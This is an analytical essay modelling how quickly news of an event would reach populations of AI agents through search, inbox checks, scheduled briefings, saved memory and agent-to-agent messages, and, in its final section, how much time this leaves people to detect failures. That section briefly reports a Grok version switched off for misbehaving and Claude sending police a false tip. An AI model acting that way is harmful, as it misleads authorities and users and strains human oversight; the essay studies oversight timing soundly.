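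Zuckerberg told investors on a call that about a quarter of Muse's users engage with it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That would be around 2.5 million people in October. The number of Muse agents working on a given day could be higher, because Muse can continue a task for someone who doesn't open the app, or lower, because many of those people may only be asking it a question. Shopping is the most common use, followed by personal productivity and connections to services such as email and calendars. The email connections probably matter most for exposure to news. If 1% of 10 million accounts had Muse check an inbox every hour, it would make 2.4 million checks a day.

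### How many people schedule a news briefing?

There seems to be no public figure for this. OpenAI's help page lists how many scheduled tasks a user can have active at once, from three on a free account to fifteen on the most expensive plans, but not how many people have any or what the tasks are for.

Counts of user requests are a poor measure of how often agents read the news. Someone who asks once for a briefing every weekday morning adds one request to the data, but the agent then runs about 260 times a year. Even if briefings are a tiny share of requests, they could make up a large share of the runs in which agents read the news.

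The number of briefings may depend more on companies' defaults than on public interest in the news. dantaylorwatt expects that most people won't set up a briefing themselves but will use one if it appears on their phone and needs only a tap. Companies already create some tasks that users didn't request. For example, when a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT, OpenAI may add a weekly finances update that the user has to switch off. If a daily news summary were introduced the same way, many assistants would encounter the morning's headlines, including those of people who had never asked for news.

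## When an agent searches, would the event appear in what it reads?

An agent that searches for a news event can usually find it within a day of it happening, and sometimes within hours. If the agent is searching for something else, it will seldom come across the event unless its results include pages that the event has changed. Minor stories change few pages outside the news, but a crisis can change many. Three days after the German government announced its first pandemic shutdown in March 2020, close to 10% of German company websites mentioned the virus.

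### Narrow queries and long lists of results

Chat assistants write their own search queries, often several for one user message. Amani and colleagues counted these queries and the URLs returned in the donated conversations.

| Platform | Queries per searched prompt | Addresses per query | Addresses per searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14 | 43 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9 | 41 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9 | 17 |
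| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5 | 14 |

ChatGPT's averages come only from turns where the donated files include the queries. Across all turns in which it searched, ChatGPT received about 28 addresses per turn.

A longer list of results gives the event more chances to appear. If each result had an independent 1% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention would be about 16% for 17 results and 35% for 43. Real results are not independent, because they all match similar queries. If one page about hotels in a city mentions an earthquake there, several others probably do too, while forty pages about French grammar probably all omit it. Mentions therefore cluster in fewer searches than these figures suggest.

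How often a model searches also matters more than the length of the list of addresses it receives. In the researchers' test with identical prompts, GPT-5.3-chat received about 35 addresses for each prompt it searched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 21. But Claude searched on so many more prompts that it received 17,086 addresses in total, compared with 4,940 for GPT-5.3-chat.

Assistants are less likely to come across news by chance because their search queries are specific. Their queries were longer than the two to four words people typically type into a search engine, and when an assistant searched in several rounds, its later queries tended to add exact dates, places and names. Each detail filters out unrelated pages. If a user asks where to stay in Lisbon, the assistant might first search for hotels there, which excludes nearly all pages about an election in Japan. A later search for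 parking at one named hotel may also exclude the travel guide that mentions a strike at Lisbon's airport.

Dates can have the opposite effect, because a query that includes this week's date favours recently updated pages, which are the most likely to mention something that has just happened. Amani and colleagues measured how specific the queries were but not how much news they returned, so the net effect of the added dates is unknown.

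An assistant could also follow up on news it finds by accident. On ChatGPT and Claude, most new words in later queries came from the conversation, and earlier search results contributed little. On Grok, earlier results were also a meaningful source. A headline in the first set of results is therefore more likely to influence the next query on Grok than on ChatGPT or Claude, and that query could find a full article about the event.

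### Titles, extracts and full pages

An agent may read only some of the pages its searches return. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), a test of how well models answer questions about recent news, describes a simple search agent. For each query, the model receives the top ten results, each with a title, an address and a relevant extract. As in Claude Code, the model must make a separate request to read a full page. The standard test allows five queries and five page visits, so a model that used its whole allowance would see up to 50 titles and extracts but only five full pages.

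Commercial products may divide the work differently, but a search tool that picks extracts to match the query will tend to leave out an unrelated headline at the side of the page. A model is more likely to see that headline if it opens the page.

The links in an assistant's answer are a poor record of what it has read. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the web addresses it received and Grok cited under 2%. Amani and colleagues also found that between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, depending on the model and setting, matched a page that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. The models may have known some of those facts from training. Even so, counting links to news stories would probably miss much of an assistant's exposure to news.

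### Can an agent that asks find today's news?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day reporting from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, an AI model turned articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place. All six chatbots answered the same questions at the same time, with web search switched on.

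| Chatbot | Correct answers | Responses citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0.0% |

To see how much of this depended on search, the researchers switched it off for the US and Canadian questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots still got 51% to 61% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because they had learned a lot in training about the people and places in the news. Grok 4 averaged 12.2 mistakes on each day's 25 questions without search and 0.8 with it, so search removed about 93% of its errors. For GPT-5, search removed about 73%.

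Multiple-choice questions make the chatbots look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to produce the answers themselves.

These results show that details of the day's news are usually available to a chatbot that looks for them. They don't show much about whether an agent would come across news while searching for something else, because every question was about something in the news, and many of the questions revealed the event. One question was when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur, India, so a chatbot would have learned of the crash from the question even if its search had found nothing.

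A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the search missed the event, either. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. In one example, also described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. Similarly, a chatbot might give the wrong time for the Kanpur crash after reading a good report of the accident, but it would still have been exposed to the news.

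*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about why models fail. It tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about facts that change quickly. The models mainly failed at reasoning about what they had found, often because other pages contradicted the correct one. The difference may come from the questions, since some of Hu and colleagues' came from a set that its creators had revised until leading models consistently failed, while Suzgun and colleagues mostly asked for one detail from one article.

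Which explanation applies matters for exposure, because a model encounters an event only if it finds a report of it. A model that finds the report but believes an older page has still encountered the event, although it may be less likely to act on the news. Search engines can also rank outdated pages above fresh ones, which Hu and colleagues list as a possible cause of failure. An agent that looked up the president of Venezuela an hour after Maduro's capture could have received years of pages naming him as president and none about the raid.

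### How soon after publication?

The BBC test puts a rough upper limit on the delay between publication and retrieval. The researchers typically asked their questions within 24 hours of publication, and by then the better chatbots could find most of the answers. But some of the answers didn't depend on that day's news. One Turkish question asked when a district of Ankara had separated from its neighbour, which was background to a story about the district's mayor. Other articles followed up on stories that search engines had had days to index.

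Retrieval can probably be faster, since two chatbots answered correctly within hours of Maduro's capture. But neither that case nor the BBC test shows how soon after the first report a search would find the event. For an agent with live search, that delay could be a few minutes for a major story and much longer for an article on a small site that search engines rarely visit. Cached search adds further delay.

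Language and place affect the delay too. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The chatbots could write and reason in Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the search systems, which often returned English pages. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions. The researchers sent all their requests from the United States, which may have made this worse. BBC Hindi also publishes more local stories, and the chatbots did badly on those in every language.

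An agent that searches for an incident in one village may therefore find nothing about it for a day or more. It is far more likely to find news of a war, since outlets in many languages would cover it and an agent that missed the Hindi reports could still find the English ones.

### Different chatbots use different sources

Two assistants that run the same search may receive quite different pages. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok and also ranked high on DeepSeek. Neither was among the leading sites on Claude, where GitHub, Microsoft's technical documentation and the programming forum Stack Overflow ranked highest. This may be partly because Claude's users asked more programming questions.

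A search that favours Reddit probably returns more incidental news than one that favours software documentation. People on Reddit can discuss an event within minutes, and a thread about cheap flights can turn into one about a closed airport.

Grok may also get news earlier from the social network X. Suzgun and colleagues quote Grok's published instructions, which encourage wide searches of X and mention "real time fast moving events". Eyewitnesses often post before news sites publish an article, so Grok could find posts about an explosion before other chatbots can find anything, though the first posts are also more likely to be wrong.

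The chatbots' use of the BBC varied just as much. Grok cited it in more than a quarter of its answers. Claude never cited it but still answered 90% of the questions correctly, so other sources must have had most of the same facts. Suzgun and colleagues think the differences partly reflect how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, which fetch web pages automatically. The figures for the two Gemini models may be too low, because some of their citations were redirect links that the researchers couldn't trace automatically.

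### Do publishers' blocks keep the news out?

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a public file called robots.txt. AI companies typically use one crawler to collect training data, another to build a search index and a third to open pages needed for a user's request. The search and page-opening crawlers matter most for breaking news. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a count by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, covers about 500 publishers.

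| Crawler | Purpose | Publishers that block it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 38.1% |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Search index | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Opening pages for users | 24.8% |
| Claude-SearchBot (Anthropic) | Search index | 19.3% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Opening pages for users | 18.3% |
| bingbot (Microsoft) | Search index | 1.2% |

About half the publishers block none of the 63 crawlers that IPTC tracks. An agent that searches through Bing should find nearly all the publishers in the index, though it may not be able to open every page.

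Big news organisations seem to block more. The company BuzzStream found that 71 of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler used for live search or retrieval, according to Search Engine Journal. The share that blocks any particular chatbot is lower, because the count includes sites that block only one of several crawlers. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a report by the consultancy FT Strategies, found that 39 of 70 large publishers fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in July 2026, but only 16 fully blocked its search crawler. Many publishers want to appear in ChatGPT's answers even if they don't want OpenAI to train on their archives.

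A robots.txt block is a request that a crawler can ignore, and it doesn't show whether the publisher has a private agreement with the AI company. The Associated Press blocks OpenAI's training crawler but has a content agreement with the company, and the Spanish newspaper El País blocks Perplexity's crawler although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity. FT Strategies points out that a publisher can block public crawlers and still supply articles through a licensed feed.

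Even if every crawler obeyed, blocks would do little to hide a major story. Suppose a quarter of outlets block a given chatbot, and each decides independently. If k outlets report an event, the chance that all of them block the chatbot is

0.25ᵏ.

If a quarter of outlets block an agent, and each decides independently, the chance that every outlet covering an event blocks it is 25% for one outlet, 1.6% for three and about one in a million for ten. Outlets with the same owner often share a policy, so the true chance for ten is higher. But even with BuzzStream's figure of 71% instead of a quarter, the same calculation gives only about 3% for ten outlets. Blocks are therefore very unlikely to hide a widely covered event such as a war, though they could hide a local story that only one newspaper covers.

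Robots.txt restrictions may have more effect on which account of the event an agent reads than on whether it reads about the event at all. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which examined changes in robots.txt files over time, found 27 reputable news sites that had explicitly allowed an AI crawler and later blocked it completely, but only one misinformation site that had done the same. As reputable outlets block AI crawlers, an agent that searches in the first hour after an event may be more likely to get its account from an unreliable site.

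Websites outside the news industry are much less likely to block AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that about 6% of websites in general disallowed the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to open pages for users. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that just under 60% of the 500 leading news publishers block AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of leading retailers. Once an event appears on shop and company pages, agents can usually read about it there.

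### Three events of different reach

Larger events are mentioned on more pages, and an event's subject affects which agents open those pages. The table below is a rough guess at the first day or two after three hypothetical events.

| Event | Pages likely to mention it | Agents likely to encounter it |
|---|---|---|
| A company withdraws a medicine for a rare disease | The company's and the regulator's sites, a few medical publications | Agents that look up the medicine or follow the company |
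| A finance minister resigns | News sites, Wikipedia, social media, financial sites | Also agents that research the country or read feeds and newsletters |
| A volcanic eruption closes the airspace over a continent | All of these, plus sites of airlines, hotels, delivery firms, shops and government offices | Also agents that book travel, buy goods or answer customers |

Whether an agent reads about the medicine's withdrawal depends far more on the subject of its search than on the size of the story. A pharmacist's agent checking a dosage could find the news within hours, while an agent comparing insurance prices might never encounter it. Publishers' blocks could also affect whether an agent finds the story, because so few sites would carry it.

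The minister's resignation would appear on thousands of pages, but mostly ones that report or discuss the news. An agent searching for a recipe or an error message would be unlikely to open any of them. It would be most likely to come across the news by chance on a busy general site, such as a forum, or through a query that included the country's name.

Narrow queries are less likely to filter out news of the eruption. An agent that looks up the check-in time at one named hotel may find a notice about the eruption at the top of the hotel's page. A shop's delivery page or a government page about passports could carry a similar notice.

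### How the pandemic spread to company websites

Dörr, Kinne and colleagues made a good measurement of this kind of spread before AI agents were common, in *An integrated data framework for policy guidance during the coronavirus pandemic* (2022). To get an early picture of how the pandemic was affecting German businesses, they searched the websites of about 1.18 million companies for COVID-19 and related terms 13 times between mid-March and the end of May 2020. They downloaded up to five pages per site, starting with those with the shortest addresses, which are usually the home page and other main pages.

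The government announced the first national shutdown on 16 March. Three days later, more than 110,000 companies mentioned the virus on their sites. The researchers found that 202,076 companies (17%) had done so at some point by the end of May, more than half of them by 19 March.

If today's agents had existed then, they would have learned what was happening from many of the notices. Of the companies that mentioned the virus, 63% described changes such as new opening hours or hygiene rules, and about a third reported problems such as closures, cancelled events or late deliveries. The share reporting problems was 77% in entertainment and the creative industries and 58% in hotels and catering, but under 20% in mechanical engineering. An agent booking a concert would probably have read about cancellations, while one ordering machine parts might have found only a general statement about the virus.

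The figures allow a rough estimate of incidental exposure. Suppose an agent had opened one page on each of five randomly chosen company sites on 19 March. If every page on the affected sites had mentioned the virus, the agent's chance of encountering it would have been

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

But the researchers counted a site if any of the pages they downloaded mentioned the virus. If only one page in five did, the chance would have been

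1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

The lower figure may be closer for an agent that searches, because a specific query often leads to a page deep within a site, while notices tend to be on the main pages. An agent that goes to the home page first would be more likely to see a notice. Either agent could have seen one without visiting a news site or asking about the pandemic.

Few events would appear on this many company websites. The shutdown affected nearly every business in the country, and the virus had already been in the news for weeks, so some of the notices probably dated from before the announcement. An earthquake or a coup would start with no mentions, and unless it disrupted businesses across a whole country, it would probably never appear on 10% of company websites.

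## How fast would news of an event spread through a population of agents?

News of a major event would probably reach some agents within seconds of appearing online, but most agents might never encounter it. In an illustrative calculation with a million agents, the first encounters the news in about half a second, 9% have encountered it after a day, and 14% after a week. A small group of always-on agents accounts for nearly all the early exposures. The real spread would be less smooth, because many agents run at the same hours and many users ask about the same event at once.

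### From one agent to a population

An agent's exposure rate is the product of three numbers:

rate = tasks per day × chance that a task retrieves fresh content × chance that the content reports the event

Fresh content includes incoming messages as well as web pages. An agent that does ten tasks a day, retrieves fresh content in a tenth of them and finds the event in 2% of that content is exposed to the event at a rate of 0.02 times a day, or once every 50 days on average.

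The number of agents that have encountered the news grows more slowly than the number of exposures, because some exposures happen to agents that already had it. In any short period, the same fraction of the remaining unexposed agents encounter the news for the first time. The unexposed share therefore shrinks by a constant proportion, as a radioactive material does, and after t days the share of the group exposed at least once is

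1 − exp(−rate × t),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When rate × t is small, the result is almost equal to it. At a rate of one exposure a day, 63% of agents have encountered the news after a day, some of them several times.

For a population made up of several groups, each group's share is weighted by its size:

share exposed = Σ wᵢ × (1 − exp(−rateᵢ × t)),

where wᵢ is the fraction of all agents that belong to group i.

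The formula assumes that exposures happen independently, at random times and at a constant rate. Time starts when the sources that agents read first report the event, which may be minutes or hours after it happens.

### One million agents

All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

| Group | Agents | Tasks per day × fresh content × event reported | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 600,000 | 10 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.0005 |
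| Chat assistants | 300,000 | 10 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Always-on agents | 100,000 | 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 1.8 |

Together the groups have 300 + 6,000 + 180,000 = 186,300 exposures a day, or just over two a second, so the average wait for the first one is about half a second.

| Share exposed at least once | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.35% |
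| Chat assistants | 0.08% | 2.0% | 13.1% |
| Always-on agents | 7.2% | 83.5% | almost 100% |
| Whole population | 0.75% | 9.0% | 14.1% |

The always-on agents make up a tenth of the population but account for 97% of the exposures. Once nearly all of them have encountered the news, the curve flattens, and further growth comes mostly from the chat assistants. At these rates, it would take about a year for half the population to encounter the event, though hardly anyone would still be writing about it by then.

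Applying the average rate to every agent would seriously overstate how fast the news spreads. The average is 0.186 exposures per agent per day, and if every agent had that rate, the news would reach 17% of them after a day and 73% after a week. The mixed population has the same total number of exposures, but most go to always-on agents that already have the news.

### Which inputs rest on measurements?

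The example's best-supported input is the number of searches per chat assistant, which is assumed to be one a day (10 × 0.10). Infostart's *Szoros a verseny, ott liheg a Google nyakában a ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many searches as Google, or roughly 3.2 billion a day by the article's calculation. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 2.7 searches per user per day.

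OpenAI was preparing to go public when it released the figure, so it had a reason to make it large. ynet's *גוגל, מאחורייך* adds that OpenAI counts any request that makes ChatGPT fetch data from the web, which outsiders can hardly check. If OpenAI actually counted the queries ChatGPT writes, the number of searches by users would fall to just under one a day, because Amani and colleagues found about three queries for each message that led to a search. The assumption of one search therefore looks reasonable, or somewhat low.

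For coding agents, the 5% chance of retrieving fresh content is near the low end of the range that session records support. Ten tasks a day is probably too many if a task means a session. Liu and colleagues' GitHub Copilot data average 0.6 sessions per user per day, and the records that Zhu and colleagues began collecting have a similar average. Ten might be about right if each prompt counted as a task, but then a smaller share of tasks would involve the web. Either way, the error has little effect because coding agents contribute only 0.03 percentage points to the 9.0%.

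Four tasks a day may be far too few for an always-on agent. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour in some setups, to read a checklist and report anything that needs attention. An agent on the half-hourly schedule wakes 48 times a day. Many of those runs find nothing to do, so a 45% chance of finding the event is far too high for each one. But if only 3.75% of the 48 runs found it, the agent would encounter the event 1.8 times a day, the same rate as four tasks at 45%.

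Much of the input to these agents is automatic. *TraceDance* (2026), which collected records of agents in real use, found that users wrote 30.8% of the input turns in OpenClaw sessions, compared with 74.8% in Claude Code. The harness generated the rest, including scheduled wake-ups, reminders and instructions for particular skills.

No study directly measures the chance that fresh content reports a given event, so this input is a guess for all three groups. The 2% for chat assistants equals the lower estimate of the share of German company pages that mentioned COVID-19 three days after the first shutdown. The chance could be higher because a search returns several pages and a user may ask about the event directly, or lower because few events affect as many businesses as the pandemic did. There is even less evidence for the 50% for always-on agents. It might be right for an agent that reads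 the headlines every morning, but it would be much too high for one that checks a parcel's location.

The group sizes are also guesses. Meta had about 10 million Muse accounts in October, while ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so if each user's assistant counted as one agent, almost all agents would be chat assistants.

| Change to the example | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
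| None | 0.75% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Always-on agents find the event in 5% of fresh content, not 50% | 0.10% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| One always-on agent in five has all of that group's exposures | 0.65% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Chat assistants search 2.7 times a day | 0.79% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| Coding agents have a rate of 0.02 | 0.80% | 10.1% | 21.8% |
| 95% chat assistants, 4% coding agents, 1% always-on agents | 0.15% | 2.7% | 13.4% |

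In the third row, a fifth of the always-on agents read news constantly and the rest never see any. This barely changes the figure for the first hour, when few agents have encountered the event twice, but cuts the first-day figure by more than two-thirds. An estimate based on the average exposure rate could therefore be accurate for the first hour but far too high for the first day.

The rate of 0.02 for coding agents would be appropriate for major news about software, or if these agents used the web more. It adds only about one percentage point to the first day's total but more than seven to the week's, so coding agents could matter a good deal for an event that stayed in the news.

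The first exposure comes quickly in every row of the table. Even if the event were a hundred times less likely to appear in any group's content, the average wait for the first exposure would be about 46 seconds. In that case, about 0.2% of agents would encounter the event in a day and 1.2% in a week.

### When sessions forget

The figures so far count every agent that has ever encountered the news. If each task starts in a new session and the story stays equally prominent, the share of tasks that encounter the news is constant. It is simply the second and third inputs multiplied together:

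- Coding agents: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005%
- Chat assistants: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%
- Always-on agents: 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

Across the whole population, this comes to 2.0% of tasks on both the first day and the seventh. The share of agents that have the news in context at a given moment would depend on how long each kind of task takes and how early in the task the agent encounters the news. For example, an agent that spends one minute checking an inbox every hour can see the news at each check and still not have it in context nearly all the time.

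### Saved memory

Saved memory raises these shares. For example, an OpenClaw agent loads its file of long-term knowledge into the context when a session starts, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*.

Suppose a fifth of an always-on agent's exposures lead it to save a note about the event. At a rate of 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 a day, 30% of these agents would have such a note after one day and 92% after a week. Agents without a note would still find the news in 45% of their tasks. The share of tasks with the news in context would therefore rise from 45% to

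0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 ≈ 62%

after a day, and to about 96% after a week. The choice of a fifth is arbitrary, but even a low rate of saving builds up if agents never delete the notes.

How a user sets up a scheduled job affects how much carries over between runs. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, a job can run in a fresh session or in one that keeps its context from run to run. By default, even a fresh-session job posts a short summary to the agent's main session, so a headline in the summary would remain there after the job ended.

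Claude Code has similar options, according to Anthropic's documentation. A prompt that repeats within an open session adds to the same context each time, but its schedule expires after seven days. Scheduled tasks in the desktop app or the cloud start a fresh session for every run.

### Messages between agents

Agents can also pass the news on. The more agents that have it, the more messages mention it, so the exposure rate rises as the news spreads. If F is the share of a group already exposed, the share grows at the rate

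dF/dt = (r + qF)(1 − F).

Here r is the rate from outside sources, and q is the number of reports a day that an agent would receive from other agents if they all had the news.

The results below are for a group of always-on agents with r = 0.18, the lower value in the table, and an invented q of 2.

| Time since the news appeared | Exposed without messages | Exposed with messages |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.7% | 0.8% |
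| One day | 16% | 39% |
| Three days | 42% | 98% |

Messages between agents make little difference in the first hour, when hardly any agents have news to pass on. By the third day, messages have reached nearly every agent. The equation assumes that any agent can receive messages from any other, which would be false for agents that work in separate companies.

A shared network comes closer to meeting that assumption. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes a Moltbook experiment in which each agent had to read its notifications and reply to comments in every session. The agents averaged about 57 sessions a day, so a popular post about an earthquake could have reached many of them within an hour. Most commercial agents don't routinely check a shared network, so q may be close to zero for them.

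### When everyone asks about the same event

Users would ask chat assistants about major news on the day it broke, and the constant rate of 0.02 doesn't account for this. Companies don't seem to have published hourly counts of chatbot questions around a major event. The Decoder's *ChatGPT usage for news surges as Google news searches decline* reports Similarweb's finding that news-related ChatGPT prompts rose 212% between January 2024 and May 2025, which doesn't show how questions change in the hours around an event. ChatGPT also gained many users over that period, and 86% of the news prompts concerned stocks, finance, sports or weather.

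Search engines provide an older example. eWeek's *Search Sites Report Surge In Attack-Related Queries* (2001) quotes a Google spokeswoman as saying that news-related searches on 11 September 2001 were 60 times as common as the day before. Google's total traffic, 120 million hits, was roughly normal, so people mostly searched for different things instead of searching more. If each hit was a search, news made up at most about 1.7% of searches the day before, since 60 times a larger share would exceed 100%.

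A similar shift in chat assistants' work would raise the chance that retrieved content reports the event, with little change in the number of searches. If that chance rose from 2% to 20%, the share of the million agents exposed would rise from 0.75% to 0.97% after an hour and from 9.0% to 13.8% after a day. The effect would be much larger in a population made up mostly of chat assistants.

Heavy demand can also make news harder to retrieve. On 11 September 2001, traffic to major news sites was more than a thousand times the norm and made some of them unreachable, according to the Pew Research Center. CNN had over nine million requests an hour for its main page. News organisations cut their main pages down to plain text, and many removed every story unrelated to the attacks. An agent that opened one of those pages for any purpose would have found little other news. Large sites can handle far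 more traffic now, and an agent that couldn't open a page might still learn of the event from the title in its search results.

More recent evidence about early questions comes from Grok, which people can tag under posts on X. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that people tagged it mainly to get information or check a claim. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. On posts that eventually displayed a Community Note (a correction written by other X users), the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

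The median note, counting those never displayed, was written half an hour after the question, so both groups seem to have been reacting to fresh posts. When the post reports a new event, the user's question exposes Grok to it even if Grok doesn't search. But many of these posts were probably not breaking news, and the figures don't measure how much questions increased after any one event.

### Agents that wake at the same time

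Scheduled agents tend to start at the same times. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* notes that developers often choose midnight or the start of an hour, which overloads servers. OpenClaw's example morning briefing runs at exactly 7:00 and has the agent summarise overnight updates.

If all 100,000 always-on agents in the example ran a task at 7:00, when the event was already in the news, 45,000 would encounter it almost at once. The smooth curve takes about eight hours to reach that number. If the news appeared at 7:01, none of the agents would encounter it until their next scheduled task. If each task had an independent 45% chance of encountering the news, four fixed tasks a day would expose 91% of the group by the end of the day (1 − 0.55⁴), compared with 83.5% on the smooth curve.

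Companies spread out some of these jobs to protect their servers. OpenClaw delays hourly jobs by up to five minutes but runs jobs set for a particular hour, such as 7:00, on time. In Claude Code, a repeating task in an open session can start late by up to half the time until its next run, capped at 30 minutes. Tasks that run every five minutes have no delay. If the 45,000 exposures were spread evenly over half an hour, there would be 1,500 a minute.

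Time zones spread exposure over a longer period. Daily cloud tasks in Claude Code run at 9:00 local time unless the user chooses another hour, according to Anthropic. In winter, 9:00 comes five hours later in New York than in London, eight hours later in Los Angeles and fifteen hours later in Tokyo. News that appeared at 8:30 in London could reach these agents in waves through the rest of the day and the following night.

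Agents that wait for a message start when it arrives, so the sender determines the timing. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists incoming Gmail messages and signals from other programs among the triggers for a job. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* also describes jobs that start when a continuously running program produces new output. A newspaper that emailed an alert to a million subscribers could start thousands of their agents within minutes, at any hour.

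### Caches and changes by providers

When a cached index is refreshed to include the event, the exposure rate jumps, but the share of agents exposed rises gradually because each agent still has to search before encountering the event. If the chat assistants in the example depended on an index that took six hours to include the story, 1.5% of them would have encountered it after a day instead of 2.0%.

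In September 2001, the delay was much longer. Amit Singhal, a senior engineer at Google, recalled in a video quoted by Poynter (2011) that Google's index was a month old. Searches for the New York towers returned nothing about the attacks, so Google put links to news organisations on its front page. ClickZ's *Finding Disaster Coverage At Search Engines* describes similar changes elsewhere. On the portal iWon, the first result for "World Trade Center" was a specially added link to CNN, but the third still offered a live view from the top of the building.

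An AI company could now do the same for every new session by adding a sentence about the event to its assistants' standing instructions. With ten sessions a day, 34% of the chat assistants would be exposed within an hour and nearly all of them within a day. About 11% of the whole population would be exposed after an hour and 38% after a day. This change has a larger effect on the first hour than any other considered here. A company could also turn search off, which would stop exposure through search just as abruptly but would not remove what was already in a session's context.

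### How people hear the news

Researchers have timed the spread of news among people since the 1940s. Deutschmann and Danielson (1960), in *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story*, studied three events in three American cities by telephoning households about a day after each event. News of President Eisenhower's stroke in November 1957 took about ten hours to reach two-thirds of the people surveyed in Lansing, Michigan. News of Explorer I, the first American satellite, took three to four hours to reach about half of the people surveyed.

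The exposure formula can turn such figures into daily rates. If a share S has heard after t days, the constant rate that would produce it is

−ln(1 − S) / t.

News of some events has spread much faster than news of those two. Deutschmann and Danielson cite a study in which 90% of a group of college students had heard of President Roosevelt's death within an hour. History of Information's *The Assassination of John F. Kennedy & its Coverage on Radio* quotes a book's figure that 68% of Americans knew within half an hour that Kennedy had been shot. In *The Death of Osama bin Laden* (2013), King, Glascock and Levitt surveyed 325 students and found that 79.4% had heard the news by midnight, about 85 minutes after President Obama began his announcement.

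| News and audience | Share reached | Time | Equivalent rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's death, students | 90% | 1 hour | 55 |
| Kennedy's shooting, Americans | 68% | 30 minutes | 55 |
| Bin Laden's death, students | 79% | 85 minutes | 27 |
| Explorer I, three cities | about 50% | 3–4 hours | 4–6 |
| Eisenhower's stroke, Lansing | 67% | 10 hours | 2.6 |
| Always-on agents in the example | 83.5% | 1 day | 1.8 |
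| Chat assistants in the example | 2.0% | 1 day | 0.02 |

The rate for bin Laden's death is probably too high, because reports had begun to leak more than an hour before Obama spoke. But even the slowest human rate in the table is over 100 times the chat assistants' rate and more than 5,000 times the coding agents'. Agents can react to a headline in seconds, but most are far less likely than a person to come across one.

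People also pass news on more readily than most agents do. In one study, 85% of students first heard of Roosevelt's death by word of mouth, and two-fifths of King and colleagues' students first heard of bin Laden's death on a social networking site. In Deutschmann and Danielson's samples, 88% of people first heard the news from the media. They suggest that word of mouth was more common in the Roosevelt study because the students lived close together and met often. An agent on Moltbook resembles those students more than an inbox monitor that reports to one person does.

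The human curves were uneven too. Deutschmann and Danielson write that the spread "shut down for the night" in every case and resumed the next morning. An agent in the cloud could keep reading overnight, but some agents would also pause, because a repeating Claude Code task runs only while its session is open and many people close their laptops in the evening.

By the time of the interviews, 93% of the people in Deutschmann and Danielson's samples had heard the news. The other 7% would not necessarily have heard it soon. In a national survey six months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, 15% of people with only a grade-school education still knew nothing about satellites. In the agent example, the news has not reached 86% of the population after a week, and about two-thirds of those unreached agents are coding agents.

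## Would uneven exposure give people time to detect and respond?

Uneven exposure could give people time to act, but only if they notice the first failures and respond quickly. In the example with a million agents, 3.8% would already have been exposed if people responded six hours after the news appeared, and 33% if they responded after 60 days. Real delays have varied about as widely. xAI switched off a misbehaving version of its chatbot Grok after 16 hours, while Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent the police a false tip.

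### The hopeful argument
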